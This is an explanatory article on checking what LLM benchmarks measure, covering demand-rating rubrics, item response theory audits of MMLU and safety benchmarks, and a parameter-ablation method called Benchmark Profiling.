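Zhou and colleagues find that many benchmarks fail on one count or the other. The 408 questions in the Civil Service Examination set are supposed to measure logical reasoning, but they also make considerable demands on every other scale except spatial reasoning and verbal expression. The reasoning section of LiveBench, which is meant to test only logical and spatial reasoning, has a similar problem, though its profile is based on just 56 questions. A model that reasons well could therefore do badly on either set because it lacks some other ability.

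TempReason, TimeDial and TimeQA, three sets of questions about time, are weak on sensitivity because they cover only a narrow range of difficulty in temporal reasoning. TimeDial and TimeQA also make low demands throughout, so they may be too easy. This judgement is less certain than the one on the civil service questions, because none of the 18 scales measures temporal reasoning. It presumably rests on related scales, such as those for logical and quantitative reasoning.

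MMLU-Pro's questions span a wide range of demand levels and draw on a mix of abilities, so its average score can separate weak models from strong ones but doesn't show what the strong ones are better at. Zhou and colleagues record its stated aim as measuring "knowledge and reasoning", so the mix makes the benchmark less specific only when someone reads the score as evidence of just one of the two.

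The profile doesn't show whether MMLU-Pro mixes abilities between questions or within them. If half the questions in a benchmark are rated 4 for knowledge and half are rated 4 for logical reasoning, the profile looks the same whether or not they are the same questions. A designer needs the ratings of individual questions to tell which is the case, and therefore whether subscores would help.

### Why tests of reasoning disagree

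One model that DeepSeek trained for reasoning, with 14 billion parameters, is close to a perfect score on GSM8K, the grade-school mathematics set, but gets only 13.3% on the hard half of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems. Someone could cite the first result to show that language models can reason and the second to show that they can't. For the *Nature* version, Zhou and colleagues profiled 12 benchmarks that researchers have used in this argument. Seven of them show how much the demands differ:

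| Benchmark | Level of reasoning demands | Other notable demands |
|---|---|---|
| SVAMP | Around 1 | Few |
| GSM8K | Low | Few |
| MATH500 | Mostly 2 to 3 | Formal science knowledge |
| GPQA | Around 3 | Expert scientific knowledge |
| BIG-Bench Extra Hard | Mostly 3 to 4 | Volume, atypicality |
| OlymMATH, hard half | Mostly 4 | Formal science knowledge, atypicality, volume |
| USAMO 2025 | Mostly 4 to 5 | Formal science knowledge, atypicality, volume |

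The DeepSeek model's two scores are compatible, given the levels of reasoning the questions demand. A model that can handle reasoning up to about level 3 will do very well on GSM8K and badly on the hard half of OlymMATH. The DeepSeek model scores 61.8% on the easy half, where most reasoning demands are at level 3.

GPQA is a set of expert-level science questions designed to be hard to answer by searching the web, and developers now often cite it as a test of reasoning. Its harder subset, GPQA Diamond, has a greater share of questions that demand a lot of knowledge, but its reasoning demands are, if anything, slightly lower than those of the full set. Diamond is therefore not a tougher test of reasoning, and a model that does worse on it than on the full set may lack knowledge.

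The profiles are more debatable as a reply to *The Illusion of Thinking*, a widely discussed 2025 paper by Shojaee and colleagues. It reported that models trained to reason fail abruptly on puzzles such as the Towers of Hanoi once there are enough discs to move, and took this as evidence that they do not really reason. Zhou and colleagues answer that a larger puzzle mainly has more volume, while its reasoning demands stay around levels 2 to 4. But their answer depends on treating volume as extraneous. Someone who thinks reasoning includes carrying out a long plan without losing track could accept all the ratings and still conclude that the models reason poorly.

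### Reading off a model's ability

Researchers can also use the ratings to estimate a model's ability on each scale from its answers. For each scale, Zhou and colleagues used questions on which no other demand exceeds the one they were studying. Using only questions that make a single demand would be simpler, but they found very few of these.

To measure natural science knowledge at level 4, for example, they keep a question with a 4 on that scale only if its other ratings are all 4 or lower. The question about the 58-year-old man drops out, because it has a 5 for applied science knowledge and a model might fail it for that reason. They then work out the model's success rate at each level and fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls towards zero as the demand rises. The model's ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%. (Strictly, they use the area under the curve, which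 is almost the same number if the model nearly always succeeds at level 0.)

Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta. For natural science knowledge, 3,785 questions meet the condition: 57 at level 2, 663 at level 3, 2,366 at level 4 and 699 at level 5. The model answers 62% of them correctly, and its curve crosses 50% at 4.3. An ability of 4.3 means that the model would get about half the questions right at that level, more at level 3 and fewer at level 5.

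The average depends on how many hard questions the test includes, but the ability estimate doesn't. Zhou and colleagues imagine including the 699 level-5 questions 500 times over, which would lower the average from 62% to below 40%. If the model gets 38% of the level-5 questions right, it gets about 67% of the other 3,086 right. With 500 copies, the level-5 questions make up 99% of the test, and the average falls to just over 38%. The success rate at each level stays the same, so the curve still crosses 50% at 4.3. Item response theory also defines ability in terms of difficulty, but it estimates both from the results of many models, whereas this estimate uses only one model's results.

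Unlike copies, new questions might not be as hard as the originals. A question rated 5 for natural science knowledge can also be rated 5 for logical reasoning, since the rule excludes only questions that demand more of something else. Two models might each know the relevant science 80% of the time, but when a question also needs reasoning, one succeeds at the reasoning 90% of the time and the other 50%. If half the questions at some level need only the science and half need both, the first model scores 76% and the second 60%, ignoring lucky guesses. The method can't remove this coupling, so its estimates of the two models' knowledge would differ even though they know the same amount.

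Rating what each question demands separates abilities less well when the demands tend to occur together. Two of the correlations between scales are above 0.8, and both involve abstraction, which also correlates closely with critical thinking and logical reasoning. Because so few questions demand a lot of abstraction but little of these other abilities, a low ability on the abstraction scale could reflect a weakness in any of them. These correlations describe the questions that benchmark designers happened to write, and don't directly show whether the abilities go together in models. A designer could reduce the correlations by looking for questions with unusual combinations of ratings.

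Estimates above 5 need particular caution. The benchmark has no questions beyond level 5, so Zhou and colleagues complete the curve by assuming that every model fails at an imaginary level 20. OpenAI's o1, the strongest of the 15 models they tested, dates from December 2024 and already answered 84.3% of all the questions correctly. Estimates for stronger models will depend more on this assumption unless someone adds harder questions. Zhou and colleagues propose a second set of rubrics for levels 5 to 10.

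### Model size and reasoning training

The same 15 models give an example of what an aggregate score can hide. Six are from OpenAI, five are Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and four are versions of Qwen, with 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, that DeepSeek trained on the output of its reasoning model R1. The largest Qwen model answered 74.8% of all the questions correctly, and the largest Llama answered 68.3%. Judged by these scores alone, the Qwen model is better, even though the Llama is more than twelve times its size.

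Zhou and colleagues find that knowledge depends mostly on a model's size. Training a model to reason at length before it answers improves its logical and quantitative reasoning, as well as its ability to identify relevant information and to model other minds. Some of these gains appear even in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. A developer who saw only the total score could not tell whether a new model had improved because it was larger or because it reasoned better, and so could not predict whether it would be better at recalling medical facts.

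The comparison cannot separate the effect of reasoning training from other differences between the model families, because the 15 models do not include the original Qwen models without DeepSeek's training. The reasoning models could also write up to 16,384 tokens (pieces of words) for each answer, while the others could write only 2,000. The result for modelling other minds comes from roughly 300 questions, and Zhou and colleagues advise caution about it.

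### Predicting success on new questions

If the ratings describe what makes a question hard, they should help predict which questions a model will get right. Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest, a simple statistical predictor, for each model using only the 18 ratings and unguessability. They compared it with two predictors that use the text of the question. One averages numerical representations of the words, and the other is a fine-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B. For the *Nature* version, they added simpler comparisons, including a single GPT-4o rating of each question's overall difficulty.

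Each score in the table is the chance that a predictor gives a higher probability of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing would score 0.5. "New questions" come from tasks that the predictor saw in training, while "new tasks" and "new benchmarks" were not in its training data at all. Each score is an average over the 15 models, with more weight on the stronger ones.

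| What the predictor uses | New questions | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Question text, fine-tuned Llama | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Question text, averaged words | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Six of the ratings | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| One rating of overall difficulty | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

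The ratings predict no better than the fine-tuned Llama on familiar tasks but do better on unfamiliar ones, probably because they can't rely on the wording of a particular benchmark. Their probabilities are also more accurate on new benchmarks, where they are off by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 11 or 12 for the predictors that use the text. Training takes 4 seconds for each model, against 300 hours on a graphics processor for the fine-tuned Llama, although rating the questions takes extra work. The advantage is smaller for some stronger models. For o1, the ratings score 0.71 on new benchmarks and the fine-tuned Llama scores 0.70.

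These results show that the ratings contain useful information about difficulty, but are weaker evidence that the 18 scales correspond to 18 separate abilities. On new benchmarks, six ratings do almost as well as all 19, and the lead over a single rating of difficulty shrinks to 0.05, from 0.11 on familiar tasks. Much of what carries over to an unfamiliar benchmark may be information about how hard a question is overall.

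The three ratings unrelated to any intended ability also predict a good deal on their own. Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that extraneous demands are distorting popular benchmarks. That may be right, but atypicality and volume tend to rise with other demands, so they could partly reflect how much reasoning or knowledge a question requires. Leaving out all three ratings lowers the scores by less than 0.02.

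### Whose scales?

People chose the 18 scales, drawing on research into human, animal and artificial intelligence, and split some of them further after several rounds of discussion. Another group might have divided abilities differently. Some evidence supports the choice. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the same questions using Bloom's taxonomy, a well-known classification of educational goals, and those ratings scored only 0.66 on familiar tasks. However, on questions where a given demand was at least as high as any other, success fell as that demand rose for every scale except spatial reasoning. Zhou and colleagues attribute this exception to the shortage of spatial questions in the benchmarks, which is plausible, but the spatial scale still has little support.

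Other researchers have begun to use the ratings. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) uses them to estimate, before a model answers, how likely it is to fail. This suggests that people find the ratings useful, but it isn't an independent check on the scales.

The method is most useful to a test designer before any model has taken the test. The designer can rate the draft questions, discard those with heavy unintended demands and write more for the levels that have too few. Zhou and colleagues warn that it is hard to write a question with a 4 or 5 for reasoning without raising the other demands as well. The standard scales may also be too coarse. Law shares a scale with medicine and engineering, so a high rating for applied science knowledge on the piano question wouldn't tell the designer which legal rule was causing the difficulty. To find out, the designer would have to write a rubric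 for knowledge of contract law and check it against human raters in the same way.

A rating describes what a competent solver would need to answer a question, but a model may answer it another way, such as by remembering the case that the piano question resembles. A designer could see from a low atypicality rating that this might happen, but would have to examine the model's behaviour to find out whether it did.

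## Checking a benchmark from patterns of right and wrong answers

Benchmark results can be recorded most simply in a table with a row for each model and a column for each question, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the benchmark measures one ability, models that get the hard questions right should also get most of the easy ones right. If it mixes two abilities, some models will do better than expected on one group of questions, and other models will do better than expected on another. Researchers can test which pattern the table fits using item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models from psychometrics.

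### One ability

In the two-parameter version of IRT, the probability that a model answers a question correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Here *θ* is the model's ability and *b* is the question's difficulty, which is the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of success. The question's discrimination, *a*, sets how sharply the chance rises around that point. Researchers usually fix the scale so that the average model has an ability of 0 and the standard deviation is 1. Here are two questions of equal difficulty, with *b* = 1:

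| Model's ability | Chance of success if *a* = 2 | Chance of success if *a* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 38% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 88% | 62% |

A program searches for the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that best account for the whole table of answers, so nobody has to say beforehand how hard the questions are. A question that most models miss gets a high *b*, and one that strong models get right and weak models get wrong gets a high *a*. Answers to questions with a high *a* carry more weight, so two models with the same percentage can get different ability estimates. For example, if one model gets only the first question in the table right and another gets only the second, the first model gets the higher estimate.

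The two-parameter formula lets a weak model's chance of answering correctly fall towards zero, but a random guess on a four-option question is right a quarter of the time. A three-parameter version adds a minimum chance, *c*. With *c* at 0.25, a model of ability 0 has a 34% chance on the first question instead of 12%.

*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) also adds a ceiling, and uses it to find wrong answer keys. If stronger models are less likely to give the official answer, that answer is probably wrong. The paper applies this check to 114 models and 20,986 questions from seven benchmarks. Of the 200 most suspicious questions, 95% were mislabelled, according to GPT-5.4's summary of several strong models' verdicts. A designer can run the check on any benchmark with question-by-question results. It is worth doing before looking for extra abilities, because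 wrong keys also produce odd patterns of answers.

### Several abilities

With two abilities, the formula becomes

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*a*₁*θ*₁ + *a*₂*θ*₂ + *d*)))

Each question now has a separate discrimination for each ability, and *d* measures how easy the question is. *An Introduction to Multidimensional IRT with mirt*, a university tutorial by Briggs, gives the example of a question with *a*₁ = 0.55, *a*₂ = 0.30 and *d* = −0.88. A model that is average in both abilities has a 29% chance of answering it correctly. The question depends on both abilities but more on the first, so raising only the first to 2 increases the chance to 55%, while raising only the second to 2 increases it to 43%.

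In this formula, strength in one ability can make up for weakness in the other. A model with an average first ability could still reach 55% if its second ability were 3.67. That is unrealistic for a question like the one about the recessive allele, where skill at calculation is little help to a solver who doesn't know what the equilibrium implies. The main alternative multiplies a separate probability for each ability, so the chance of success is never higher than the lowest of those probabilities. The earlier example of models A and B worked this way, apart from guessing. Most researchers use the additive formula, and standard software fits it by default, but it may badly describe mixing within a question, which is the kind of mixing that subscores can't undo.

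Both versions need a table showing which questions each of many models answered correctly. That table is enough to estimate one ability. Researchers can estimate several abilities in two ways. In an exploratory analysis, every question may depend on every ability, and the program estimates the discriminations from the table alone. In a confirmatory analysis, the researchers first specify which questions depend on which ability, then check how well that arrangement fits the answers.

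An exploratory analysis has no unique solution. If its two dimensions are recall and reasoning, researchers could replace them with overall strength and the difference between recall and reasoning, and every answer would keep the same probability, so they can't use the table of answers to choose between the two descriptions. They choose by a convention called rotation, which usually aims to make each question depend mainly on one dimension. The direction of a dimension is also arbitrary. When Briggs fitted two dimensions to 4,493 pupils' answers to 20 reading questions, the first output gave every question a negative discrimination on the main dimension, as if better readers were less likely to answer correctly. Rotating the solution corrected this without changing any prediction.

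### The two halves of MMLU

Paquin and Jain used a confirmatory analysis to audit MMLU. They took the answers of 1,000 open models to all 14,042 questions from the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking. The models ranged from 3.2 million parameters to more than 180 billion. Many were near copies of one another, and the 1,000 entries included 869 distinct models. The difficulty estimates were still very stable, and estimates from two random groups of 500 models correlated at 0.99.

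The researchers used the split that MMLU's designers had already made, between 3,153 questions in 19 STEM subjects and 10,889 in the other 38, so they could not choose a boundary that suited their argument. They gave each language model a STEM ability and a non-STEM ability, and assumed that its answers in each group depended only on the matching ability. Their working hypothesis was that STEM questions generally require more reasoning and the others more recall.

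The two abilities correlated at 0.965 across models. A correlation above 0.99 had negligible probability in the analysis, so the abilities do not seem to be identical. A simpler check, which compares scores on equal numbers of questions from each half and corrects for measurement noise, gave a correlation of 0.977. Paquin and Jain trust the uncertainty range from this check more, because the method they used to fit the two abilities tends to understate uncertainty.

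They also hid 5% of the answers and tested which version predicted them better. The two-ability version beat the one-ability version by 243.6 nats (a unit of log-probability) over 703,696 hidden answers. According to the statistical test, the gain is far larger than chance would explain, but it averages only 0.00035 nats per answer. If the one-ability version typically gave the true outcome a probability of 60%, the two-ability version would give it about 60.02%.

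One number can therefore summarise most models' results with little loss. For 83.5% of the models, STEM and non-STEM abilities differ by no more than about a quarter of a standard deviation. The difference is much larger for a few models, including Qwen2-72B, whose STEM ability is 0.88 standard deviations higher than its non-STEM ability. For someone choosing a model for scientific work, these exceptions could matter more than the overall correlation.

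Recall and reasoning could be distinct abilities even though the two halves correlate at 0.965. Each question counts towards only one half, so the analysis can detect abilities mixed across questions but not within a single question. Suppose recall and reasoning were unrelated across models, and STEM ability were 57 parts reasoning to 43 parts recall, with the proportions reversed in the other half. The two halves would still correlate at 0.965, because each would depend heavily on both abilities.

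### What makes a question difficult

To find out what the questions demand, Paquin and Jain measured nine features of each question's text. Two are meant to capture reasoning: the number of logical and mathematical words, and the longest chain of such words linked together, weighted by how demanding each word is. Two more are meant to capture recall: the rarity of the words, and the density of named entities such as people and places. The other five concern grammar, meaning and negation. Paquin and Jain then tested whether each feature predicts difficulty to the same extent in both halves.

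The table gives six of the nine comparisons. The middle columns show how much the estimated difficulty changes when a feature increases by one unit. The features have different units, so figures can be compared across a row but not down a column. The last column gives the *p*-value after all corrections. Values below 0.05 conventionally count as evidence of a difference.

| Feature of the question | STEM | Other subjects | Corrected *p* |
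|---|---|---|---|
| Density of named entities | 0.036 | 0.000 | 0.014 |
| Distance between grammatically linked words | 0.369 | 0.015 | 0.12 |
| Rarity of words | 0.252 | −0.052 | 0.46 |
| Number of reasoning words | 0.019 | −0.001 | 0.46 |
| Concreteness of words | −0.164 | 0.588 | 0.46 |
| Longest chain of reasoning | 0.060 | 0.062 | 1.00 |

Only the difference in named-entity density remains significant after every correction. The corrections are needed because testing nine features gives nine chances of a false alarm, and because questions in the same subject resemble one another. The 14,042 questions therefore provide closer to 57 independent pieces of evidence, one per subject, than 14,042. If the questions were independent, five of the nine comparisons would count as real differences. A joint test of all nine features appears to give overwhelming evidence of a difference when the questions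 are treated as independent, but the evidence is marginal after the strictest correction for subjects (*p* = 0.060).

Paquin and Jain suggest that names in a STEM question add constraints the solver has to track, whereas in other questions they provide context that helps recall. This is plausible but hard to confirm from a coefficient of zero. The software that counted the entities normally tags numbers and quantities as well as names, so in STEM questions the feature may partly measure how many numbers the solver has to handle.

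Together, the features predict only about 3% of the variation in question difficulty across MMLU, while a question's subject alone predicts about 14%. Paquin and Jain also tried to estimate the effects of the features and the models' abilities in a single analysis. They report that this analysis failed because running the program for longer reversed the sign of two of the nine differences.

The abstract concludes that MMLU's aggregate score "primarily evaluates a model's factual retrieval capacity rather than its reasoning ability". The comparisons give this little support. The longest chain of reasoning predicts difficulty almost equally well in both halves, although the STEM half is supposed to be where reasoning matters. Neither feature meant to capture recall makes non-STEM questions measurably harder. The audit supports a more modest conclusion, that MMLU measures two separable but very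 close abilities, one for each half, but it doesn't identify either as recall or reasoning.

An experiment by MMLU-Pro's creators, which Paquin and Jain cite, gives better evidence for the retrieval claim. Asking models to reason step by step before answering did not improve their MMLU scores and sometimes lowered them, but it greatly improved their MMLU-Pro scores. Because the experiment compares the same models with and without extra reasoning, it directly tests whether reasoning raises the score.

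### Two misleading results

Paquin and Jain also checked how the difference between the halves would affect someone who used the aggregate score to choose a model for STEM work. Of the 50 models with the highest aggregate scores, 11 (22%) are not in the top 50 on STEM questions, compared with 4 (8%) on non-STEM questions.

Much of this gap arises because the STEM half has fewer questions, which makes its ranking noisier and reduces its contribution to the aggregate. When Paquin and Jain replaced the STEM questions with the same number of randomly chosen questions, 14.4% of the top 50 dropped out. When they used random blocks of whole subjects, matched for size, the figure was 22.4%, slightly more than the 22% for the real STEM questions. A buyer who needs a model for STEM work should still look at the STEM score, since 11 of the 50 choices would change. But a buyer interested in almost any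 similar-sized group of subjects has the same problem so, as Paquin and Jain point out, the 22% is not evidence that STEM requires a separate ability.

The other result shows how the guessing floor can create a false pattern. On STEM questions, Paquin and Jain measured how steeply each model's success falls as the chain of reasoning gets longer. The fall was steeper for stronger models, with a correlation of −0.77 between ability and slope. But a weak model already close to the 25% guessing floor has little room to fall. Simulated answers that included the floor but no real difference in sensitivity to chain length gave a stronger correlation, −0.90. Once Paquin and Jain built the floor into the formula, a small real effect remained. Anyone who compares how strong and weak models respond to harder multiple-choice questions needs a similar simulation.

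### MMLU subject by subject

The split into two halves may hide more specific differences. In *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) estimated a separate ability for each of 56 MMLU subjects, leaving out "miscellaneous" because its questions had too little in common. They used 13,232 questions and 4,272 models from an archived version of the same leaderboard. They also estimated a general ability, defined as the ordering of models closest on average to all the subject orderings.

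Models that did well in one subject generally did well in the others. The correlation between two subjects' scores ranged from 0.489 to 0.991, with a median of 0.916. The next table shows how closely the models' ranking in some subjects matches their general ranking, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Subject | Match with general ranking |
|---|---|
| Professional psychology | 1.000 |
| College biology | 0.997 |
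| Professional law | 0.993 |
| Formal logic | 0.961 |
| Moral scenarios | 0.901 |
| High-school mathematics | 0.886 |
| Abstract algebra | 0.847 |
| Global facts | 0.697 |
| College mathematics | 0.442 |

College mathematics departs furthest from the general ranking, and several other mathematical subjects also differ from it. This fits the idea that MMLU contains a distinct quantitative ability, which a STEM total would dilute by including biology. But the second-largest departure is global facts, which, judging by its name, should mostly test recall. A simple contrast between recall and reasoning doesn't explain why it differs so much from history and medicine, which also require many facts. Some of the departures may be noise, because abstract algebra, for instance, has only about 100 questions and models get most of them wrong.

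Xie and colleagues compared their ranking with one from a version that uses a single ability for every subject. The two rankings correlated at 0.938, but 271 models fell by more than 1,000 places in the single-ability version. Many that fell furthest had done especially well on questions in moral scenarios, professional law and elementary mathematics, to which that version gave no weight. Xie and colleagues conclude that one general ability may not be enough, especially for the quantitative subjects.

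They also found that 2,589 questions, or 19.6%, had a discrimination of zero, meaning that a right answer is no evidence of the model's ability in that subject. On average, models got only 17.1% of these questions right, which is worse than guessing, and stronger models tended to do slightly worse than weaker ones. Wrong answer keys would produce this pattern, but they probably explain only some of these questions, since the audit that Wolfe cites estimated that 6.49% of MMLU's questions contain errors. Others may have a wrong option that attracts models with partial knowledge. All 2,589 questions still count as much as any others towards the aggregate score.

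The sample is less varied than its size suggests. Members of the public made about 98% of the models by adapting or merging a small number of base models, and half of those with a recorded size have around 7 billion parameters. One series of models dominates the top of the ranking, and other users of the leaderboard had already questioned its unusually high scores. Paquin and Jain attribute Qwen2-72B's lead in STEM to tuning for reasoning, but Xie and colleagues list a model of that name as pretrained, not fine-tuned, which complicates that explanation.

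### Safety tests that track reasoning

Analysing one benchmark alone can't show whether its scores vary with an ability that another benchmark is supposed to measure. *BenchMIRT* (2026), from the non-profit AI research institute Ai2, addresses this by analysing 16 benchmarks together, using the answers of 100 open models to more than 34,000 questions. Six of the benchmarks test general reasoning and ten test safety, such as whether a model refuses harmful requests. The analysis did not use these categories. It found two main dimensions, and the same two appeared each time Ai2 repeated it.

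Ai2 named the dimensions "general reasoning" and "safety" and calculated how closely each benchmark's scores follow them. A selection of the results:

| Benchmark | Intended to measure | Correlation with "general reasoning" | Correlation with "safety" |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Reasoning | 0.97 | −0.21 |
| GPQA | Reasoning | 0.81 | −0.12 |
| MATH | Reasoning | 0.70 | −0.41 |
| HarmBench | Safety | 0.32 | −0.90 |
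| WildJailbreak | Safety | 0.14 | −0.90 |
| XSTest | Safety | 0.46 | −0.53 |
| BBQ | Safety | 0.85 | −0.06 |
| WMDP | Safety | −0.89 | 0.21 |

The negative correlations in the safety column probably reflect the arbitrary direction of the dimension. WildJailbreak and HarmBench, which test whether models comply with harmful requests, both have a correlation of −0.90 with it, so the low end of the dimension evidently corresponds to safer behaviour.

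BBQ tests for social bias, but its scores follow the reasoning dimension closely and have almost no relation to the safety dimension. One of its questions, about a grandson and a grandfather trying to book an Uber, helps explain why. A model could get it wrong because it relies on a stereotype about old people or because it loses track of who did what. A low score may therefore reflect poor reasoning more than bias.

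In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) reached the same conclusion about BBQ with different data. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. The BBQ accuracy ranking was closer to those from reasoning benchmarks than to those from other bias benchmarks, with an average correlation 0.15 higher. In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to decide who is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information, and a model might choose John through bias or through careless reading. Desai and colleagues add that BBQ accuracy is often the only measure of bias that companies report when they release a model, so readers could easily mistake an improvement in reasoning for a reduction in bias.

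WMDP tests dangerous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and in Ai2's version a model scores well if it refuses to answer or gets the answer wrong. More capable models answer more questions correctly, so they score worse, which explains the correlation of −0.89. The score can be useful for estimating how much dangerous information a model will give out. But it can't distinguish a model that has the knowledge but refuses to share it from one that lacks it, and these would behave very differently if someone found a way round the refusals.

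The analysis also finds that some individual benchmarks mix abilities. Results on HarmBench's requests for phishing emails track the safety dimension, but results on its requests for copyrighted song lyrics track it much less. Of WildJailbreak's 2,250 questions, 250 are harmless requests that a model should answer, and results on these track general reasoning more than safety. Because different questions test the different abilities, separate subscores would deal with this mixing.

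Ai2 tested the method on answers it had held back. In 79% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether a model would get a question right, compared with 70% for a simple rule based on the model's average score on that benchmark. However, the average score was slightly better at ranking models by their performance on new questions. The method's extra detail helps explain a score but isn't needed to rank models.

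### Why the dimensions need interpretation

The name "general reasoning" is Ai2's interpretation, and its own figures give some reason to doubt it. MATH, a set of competition problems, has a correlation of only 0.70 with the dimension, compared with 0.85 for BBQ. MMLU-Pro has the highest correlation, although many of its questions require specialised knowledge, so "general academic ability" might be an equally good name. Benchmarks with many questions can also have a disproportionate influence on a dimension, a risk that Xie and colleagues raise about pooling MMLU's subjects.

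The dimensions found depend on which benchmarks are analysed. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks without tests of general reasoning. They found three safety dimensions, which they called refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, whereas Ai2 found one. A single dimension explained only 47% of the variation between models, compared with 77% for all three. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to refusal strictness, so an average over the eight benchmarks would hide the difference between a truthful model and one that refuses a lot. They warn that the names only summarise which benchmarks group together, and that their data don't clearly show whether there are two dimensions or three.

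A dimension can reflect the scoring method. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks in which a language model judges free-form answers tend to rank models similarly, whatever they are supposed to measure. Sharing this scoring method predicted similar rankings better than sharing a subject such as reasoning or refusal. An analyst who looked only at the benchmarks' names might mistake the judge's effect for an ability.

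The choice of models matters just as much, because IRT can separate two abilities only if some models are relatively strong in one and others in the other. Desai and colleagues tested whether two separate abilities predicted the answers to a pair of benchmarks better than one shared ability. Using separate abilities improved prediction no more for a knowledge benchmark paired with a reasoning benchmark than for two reasoning benchmarks. It improved prediction far more for a test of refusing harmful requests paired with a test of needlessly refusing harmless ones, because models that do well on one tend to do badly on the other. The method can therefore separate abilities when models differ in this way. Its failure to separate knowledge from reasoning could mean that the benchmarks don't isolate them, or that models which improve at one usually improve at the other too.

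A question's difficulty in IRT also depends partly on which models took the test, whereas its ADeLe rating comes from the question alone. Paquin and Jain found that between 30% and 45% of MMLU's questions were noticeably easier or harder for the Yi, Mixtral or Solar models than for Llama models matched for overall ability. None of the models in Ai2's analysis came out after March 2025, and the results may not hold for newer ones.

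Estimates are unstable when they come from few models. Tests for people typically have thousands of takers and a few dozen questions, while AI benchmarks often have thousands of questions and a few dozen models. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) ran simulations under 18,000 conditions based on six benchmarks in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* Traditional fitting methods could become impractical on large benchmarks. Faster methods could give unreliable rankings and question estimates when there were few models or when the models' abilities didn't follow a bell curve. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues saw the problem in real data. They used half of their models to pick the 25 most discriminating questions in AdvBench, a test of refusals. In the other half, those questions kept only 28% of their apparent discrimination. Adding assumptions that ruled out extreme values raised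 this to 68%.

The designer of a new benchmark can reuse some existing data. Desai and colleagues have published their models' answers, and they suggest running some of the same models on the new test and comparing the rankings. This would supply the correlations that Cronbach and Meehl's account of validity requires. The designer should decide how to group the questions before seeing the results, and check any difference between groups against random groups of whole subjects, as Paquin and Jain did. The designer also needs to read the questions behind each dimension, since the answers show only that results on certain questions are correlated. Even then, as with the piano question, correlations can't separate two abilities that always improve together, and separating them requires changing the questions or the models.

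## Checking a benchmark by disabling parts of a model

If researchers could switch off a model's arithmetic and leave everything else intact, the fall in its score on each benchmark would show how much that benchmark depends on arithmetic. In *Benchmark Profiling*, Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025) tried this with ten abilities and ten benchmarks.

### How Benchmark Profiling works

The ten abilities draw on Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a standard account of human intelligence. Seven are forms of reasoning: analogical, commonsense and causal, deductive, inductive, quantitative, spatial and temporal. The other three are recalling details from a passage, recalling facts learned in training, and understanding how the people or things in a passage are related. OpenAI's o4-mini generated 2,000 multiple-choice questions with four options for each ability. One quantitative question is how many apples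 Alice has if she starts with five, gives two away and buys three more.

Kim and colleagues then looked for the parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) that matter most for each set of questions. They scored each parameter *θ* by

importance = | *θ* × ∂*L*/∂*θ* |

where *L* is the model's error on the questions. The gradient ∂*L*/∂*θ* is the rate at which the error changes as the parameter changes, so the product estimates how much the error would change if the parameter became zero. They trained a copy of the model on the questions to get the gradients, then discarded the copy.

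They set the top 1.024% of parameters in the original model's MLP layers to zero, the smallest share that had a clear effect in trials from 0.001% to 4.096%. MLP layers process each token separately, while attention layers carry information between tokens. Zeroing attention parameters as well did far more damage, cutting accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, from 77.3% to 9.0%. The model's answers could also turn into endless loops of sums.

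The last step is to run each damaged model on the benchmarks and calculate an Ability Impact Score:

AIS = (original accuracy − accuracy after zeroing) / (original accuracy − chance accuracy)

A score of 1 means accuracy fell to chance, 0 means it didn't change, and a negative score means it rose. When Kim and colleagues disabled quantitative reasoning in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 0.773 to 0.742. Chance accuracy is zero because the model has to write out a number, so the score is 0.031/0.773, or about 0.04. On NQ-Open, a set of trivia questions that the model answers from memory, accuracy fell from 0.179 to 0.136, so the score is 0.043/0.179, or about 0.24.

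### What the profiles show

Each of the ten benchmarks depended on more than one ability. Two sets of programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP, generally had the highest scores, and MBPP depended on all ten abilities to a similar degree. Benchmarks with similar labels could also have different profiles. Deductive reasoning had one of the two highest scores on BIG-Bench Logical Deduction, but it mattered much less on LogiQA, another test of logic.

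For each benchmark, the next table compares the ability suggested by the benchmark's name or purpose with the average for the other nine abilities, using the full set of scores for Llama.

| Benchmark | Expected ability | Its score | Average of the other nine | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Quantitative reasoning | 0.060 | 0.069 | Factual knowledge, 0.091 |
| CommonsenseQA | Commonsense and causal reasoning | 0.026 | 0.044 | Inductive reasoning, 0.064 |
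| LogiQA | Deductive reasoning | 0.019 | 0.013 | Commonsense and temporal reasoning, 0.033 each |
| BIG-Bench Logical Deduction | Deductive reasoning | 0.068 | 0.042 | Quantitative reasoning, 0.069 |
| NQ-Open | Factual knowledge | 0.086 | 0.068 | Spatial reasoning, 0.094 |

The 0.060 for GSM8K doesn't match the 0.04 calculated above. For quantitative reasoning on NQ-Open, the full set gives 0.070 instead of 0.24. Kim and colleagues don't explain the differences, so the exact values are unreliable. In both versions, though, arithmetic matters more for trivia than for word problems.

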